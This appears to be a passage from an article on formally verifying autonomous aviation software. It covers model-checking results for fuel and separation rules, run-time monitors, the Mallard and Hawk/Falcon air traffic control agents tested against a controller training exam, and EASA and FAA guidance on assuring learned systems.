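□ ( B(fuelLevel) → ◇ ¬B(fuelLevel) )

If the program keeps an old fuel reading when a new one arrives, it could use the old reading to approve a route that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to fly.

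The checker reported a violation after less than six minutes. The researchers traced it in four steps.

1. They ran the checker again in a slower mode that prints everything the program has stored at each stage.
2. The printout for the faulty state showed the aircraft back at the ramp after landing at Sumburgh, in Shetland, with a reading of 200 litres still in memory.
3. This suggested a fault in the plans for approach and landing, but those plans did delete the reading.
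4. A search of the whole program showed that it received a fuel level at three points and deleted one at only two. The missing deletion was at the start of the mission, when the aircraft was planning to taxi.

The researchers added the deletion to one plan and checked the property again, and this time it held. The second check took almost two hours because the checker had to explore every state instead of stopping at the first error.

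Flight simulation had not revealed this fault because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel, so choosing the wrong reading would have made no difference. This is good evidence that model checking can find errors that ordinary trials miss. However, the formula is weaker than its purpose requires, because a program could hold two readings for an hour, delete both and still satisfy it. A stricter requirement would forbid the program from holding two different fuel levels at the same moment.

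### Five hundred feet in one kind of encounter

For the 500-foot requirement, whose figure came from the rule on low flying, the researchers needed a model with distances. They recorded a manoeuvre in a flight simulator and built a simpler version for the checker. The unmanned aircraft flies straight and level towards a single intruder, which approaches head-on at a constant height and never turns. When the sensor detects the intruder, the aircraft turns right, and once the intruder is out of range it turns back to its route. The property is:

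□ ¬B(separationUnsafe)

The model adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart.

The property held with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. The model has only one run at that setting, so the check resembles an ordinary test, although the checker examines every step of the run. The researchers then checked every range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held for all of them.

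They also compared the model with the flight simulator and found that the model was too optimistic:

| Source | Smallest separation, with a 20,000-foot sensor range |
|---|---|
| Checker's model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Checker's model with a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first model let the aircraft change heading instantly. After the researchers added a realistic turn rate, the check passed again. The remaining difference of 109 feet between the model and the simulator may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still omitted. If the difference is the same at shorter ranges, the simulator would give a separation of less than 500 feet wherever the model gives less than 609. Webster and colleagues report the smallest separation only for the longest range, so readers can't tell how close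 the separations at shorter ranges came to that limit.

The result therefore covers about 1,000 variations of one encounter. The researchers note that a checker could also vary the intruder's speed, heading and starting point. But trying 1,000 values for each of four quantities would mean checking a trillion encounters. Covering every possible value would require a theorem prover.

### When the behaviour is learned

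This method suited the Executive because people had written its plans. A reinforcement learning program instead learns by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good results, so its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe such systems as black boxes that are hard to verify. They add that training often requires a simplified airspace, and that learned controllers tend to issue streams of tiny corrections that no pilot could follow by radio.

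Learned systems are also harder to repair. Webster's group fixed the fuel fault by adding one instruction, but engineers usually have to retrain a learned system to correct it, then repeat the earlier tests because retraining can change its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks, including some for collision avoidance, but these proofs cover a network's behaviour for a certain range of inputs, which is much narrower than proving a property of a whole flight.

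Formal rules can limit what a learned system does even if nobody can analyse its internal workings. One way is to use run-time monitors, like those for NASA's ICAROUS software, to check during the flight whether the system follows the rules. Suppose the aircraft must comply with an instruction within ten seconds. If the instruction arrives at 12:00:00 and the aircraft hasn't complied by 12:00:10, the monitor reports a violation. If the aircraft only had to comply "eventually", the monitor could never report a violation, because the aircraft might still comply later.

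A monitor that reports when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart detects the violation only after it has happened. Engineers therefore have to monitor an earlier warning sign, such as the predicted distance, and let a simpler program take over. They also have to work out how early the program must take over. If two aircraft are closing at 340 feet per second and the program needs 25 seconds to turn far enough away, it has to take over while they are still at least 8,500 feet apart. If it takes over later, the aircraft may collide even though the monitor detected the danger correctly.

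### Rejecting a plan before anyone flies it

Engineers can also make a planner discard any plan that would break the rules. Kent and colleagues do this in Agent Mallard, a program for controlling air traffic. Mallard takes its tactics from a library that experts helped to write, rather than learning them. But the filter examines only the plan itself, so it could also test plans from a learned planner.

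Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes on each side. This greatly reduces the number of choices. A controller who steers aircraft freely can pick from about 70 headings for each one, whereas Mallard picks a lane, a level or a speed. It repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring the others.
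2. It simulates the next hour with all the plans together. It repeats the simulation with different winds and with pilots who respond late. It also tests what happens if the radio fails and no aircraft receives another instruction for 15 minutes.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard tactic, such as moving both to parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again in case the change creates a new conflict.
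4. When it has a plan that is safe in all the simulations, it issues the instructions, each at the point where a stated condition holds. For example, an aircraft may turn only once it is more than 5 nautical miles from another.

The published results are preliminary. British controllers discussed Mallard's decisions with the researchers, and the decisions matched the controllers' reasoning. In its first tests, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Kent and colleagues say a full evaluation is ongoing.

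Even after a complete evaluation, passing the filter would not prove that a plan is safe, because Mallard simulates only a sample of possible conditions. If a plan would lead to a loss of separation in 1% of real conditions, and a filter tests it in 100 random ones, the plan has about a 37% chance of passing. The filter can also reject every plan Mallard finds, even when a safe one exists, because Mallard limits how deeply it searches. The aircraft will still be flying, so the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

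### An examination for air traffic control software

Mallard is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project tested two other agents by giving them practical exercises from the first course that NATS teaches its trainee controllers.

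The course lasts five months and is based on requirements set by the Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees direct simulated traffic through Medway, a fictional airspace, in about 30 practice exercises, and then take a test on exercises they haven't seen. The researchers recreated the practice and test exercises in a simulator. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, they decided which of the course's objectives to apply to software agents. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out radio communication, because the agents send their instructions electronically, and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

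Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, graded the agent on a four-point scale in each area and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether each area was satisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may accept an isolated slip but not a repeated fault of technique.

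The two agents represent different approaches.

- Hawk follows rules that the researchers drew from long interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. One group of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to an efficient height.
- Falcon has no such list of techniques. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights and adjusts them by an evolutionary method, which makes many variations and keeps the better ones. It looks for efficient paths that are safe and leave the sector at the agreed place and height.

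| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

Hawk's developers learned from the instructors' reports what to correct. In January, for example, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and Hawk made only short-term plans. The developers changed Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and to move aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft reached its agreed height, but Hawk still failed the examination because safety remained unsatisfactory.

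Carvell and colleagues also checked the examination itself. They replayed 19 exercises, some by human trainees and some by agents, and showed each one to at least seven instructors. The instructors' agreement about the ranking was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They were about as consistent in judging agents as in judging trainees. The researchers also tested the simulator by feeding it instructions that trainees had given. On average, its aircraft were within about a quarter of a nautical mile of their positions in the college's simulator.

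### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

The assessor confirmed that both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, as the course requires. Both still failed on safety. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure" separation by Hawk, and several situations in which Falcon made the same mistake.

Controllers ensure separation if the aircraft will stay apart even without further instructions. Suppose aircraft A is cruising at flight level 300, and aircraft B, at level 280, has to climb to 320 across A's path. The controller could clear B straight to 320, expecting it to pass through level 300 while the two are still 12 miles apart. But if B climbs slowly, it may reach level 300 just as it crosses in front of A. A careful controller would clear B only to level 290 until it has passed A. If B climbs as expected, both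 methods produce a record with no loss of separation.

The simplest formal requirement, □ separated, can't distinguish between the two records. The instructors also judged what would have happened if the controller had given no further instructions. A branching logic such as CTL can express the requirement that, at every moment, the aircraft must stay separated on all the branches where the controller gives no further instructions. Mallard's 15-minute test with no radio is close to a practical version of this requirement.

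A checker could have tested the stronger requirement if somebody had written it down. The examination was useful because the instructors applied the requirement without a formula and their reports explained what was wrong. Hawk's rules came from experts who presumably had this ability, but interviews had not been enough to give it to Hawk.

The examination is weak evidence about a finished system, though, because its three exercises cover only 90 minutes of traffic. A human who passes goes on to further training and has a lifetime of ordinary judgement, so an instructor can reasonably assume that a trainee who handles one crossing well will handle a similar one. Software may handle the tested crossing but fail when one aircraft is slightly faster. Carvell and colleagues mention only one set of three test exercises. If Hawk took the same ones again in August, some of its improvement may be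 specific to them.

The sensible order is to use the examiners first, to find requirements missing from the written rules, and then to formalise those requirements and check them over as many situations as possible. Carvell and colleagues similarly plan to turn the experts' feedback into numerical measures that developers can use.

### From "complies" to "safe"

Even if an aircraft passes every check against the Rules of the Air, its safety depends on assumptions that the checks didn't test.

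The model may be incomplete. The 500-foot check includes no wind, high ground or third aircraft, so a right turn is always available. For the head-on rule, the researchers checked that the Executive switches to its avoidance mode, but assumed that the route planner then finds a way round. The verified property would still be true if the planner produced a bad route.

Sensors may also be wrong. The formula □ ¬B(separationUnsafe) requires only that the program never store a warning that separation is unsafe. Webster and colleagues assumed accurate sensors, so in their model what the program stores always matches the real distance. On an aircraft with a dead sensor, the program would never store the warning, so the formula would hold even if the aircraft hit another one. A better requirement would refer to the real distance and state how large the sensor's error can be. For instance, if the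 error is never more than 200 feet, an aircraft that keeps a measured distance of at least 700 feet keeps a real distance of at least 500 feet.

Other pilots may not follow the rules. The intruder in the model flew straight on, although the head-on rule required it to turn right, which would have increased the distance between the aircraft. Suppose it turned left instead, at the same moment, by the same angle and at the same speed as the unmanned aircraft. Both would drift towards the same side at the same rate and collide, even though the Executive had obeyed the rule.

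Even if every aircraft follows the rules, the result may not be safe. When three drones meet at one point, each may have to give way to the next, in a circle. In Hawk's exercises, the aircraft kept to the minimum distances, but instructors still found the control unsafe.

A system can also break a rule and still act safely. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable system as one that makes good decisions in all situations, and give the example of driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They add that a certifier may need to know why a system broke a rule. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory, which is a fault, or because it has found no other way to avoid an accident, in which case it may be working as intended. A program with explicit beliefs and plans can provide this information, which is a good reason to prefer one for such decisions.

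A proof of compliance is still useful if engineers state its conditions. For example, a proof might show that an autonomous aircraft will stay 500 feet from another aircraft if its sensor error stays below a certain limit and the other aircraft doesn't turn left. Each condition then needs its own evidence, such as flight tests for the sensor and traffic records for how pilots behave. A run-time monitor can also detect the other aircraft turning left and warn the system that the proof no longer applies, while there is still time to respond.

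### What regulators accept as evidence

Developers of conventional software can already submit formal proofs. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, and a 2011 supplement to it covers formal methods. Webster and colleagues warn that a regulator would first require strict checks on the model checker itself, because an error in it could let a faulty program pass.

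Learned systems need a different kind of evidence. Aviation Today (2021) quotes early EASA guidance that proposed "learning assurance", which shifts the focus from the program to the training data and the learning process. According to that guidance, the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a system trained on samples will perform well on unseen data.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) gives the reason: it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems. The agency expects evidence that the system performs its intended function safely within stated operating limits. That includes:

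- defined requirements, with verification and validation against them
- tests of robustness, covering normal, abnormal and extreme conditions
- controls on how people chose and labelled the data, and on whether the data represent real operations
- a link between all this evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment
- monitoring after the system enters service, to detect falling performance or changes in the data

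The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. The paper doesn't mention the Rules of the Air or ask for a proof of compliance with them. Such a proof could count towards verification, but it would not replace the evidence about data.

EASA also discusses AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool needs formal approval if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without full, independent verification, but it may not need approval if somebody does verify the output this way. On this principle, a language model that drafts formulas from aviation rules would be easier to justify if engineers checked every formula.

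Much of this is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). An aircraft that makes its own decisions with little or no human intervention would be Level 3. EASA began to address Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. In September, EASA still called this draft a proposal.

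EASA counts expert systems as a form of AI in its plans for the guidance, so an agent built like Hawk, with rules written by hand, would also fall under this framework.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk applications. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and it doesn't give manufacturers an approved way to show that a learned system is safe.
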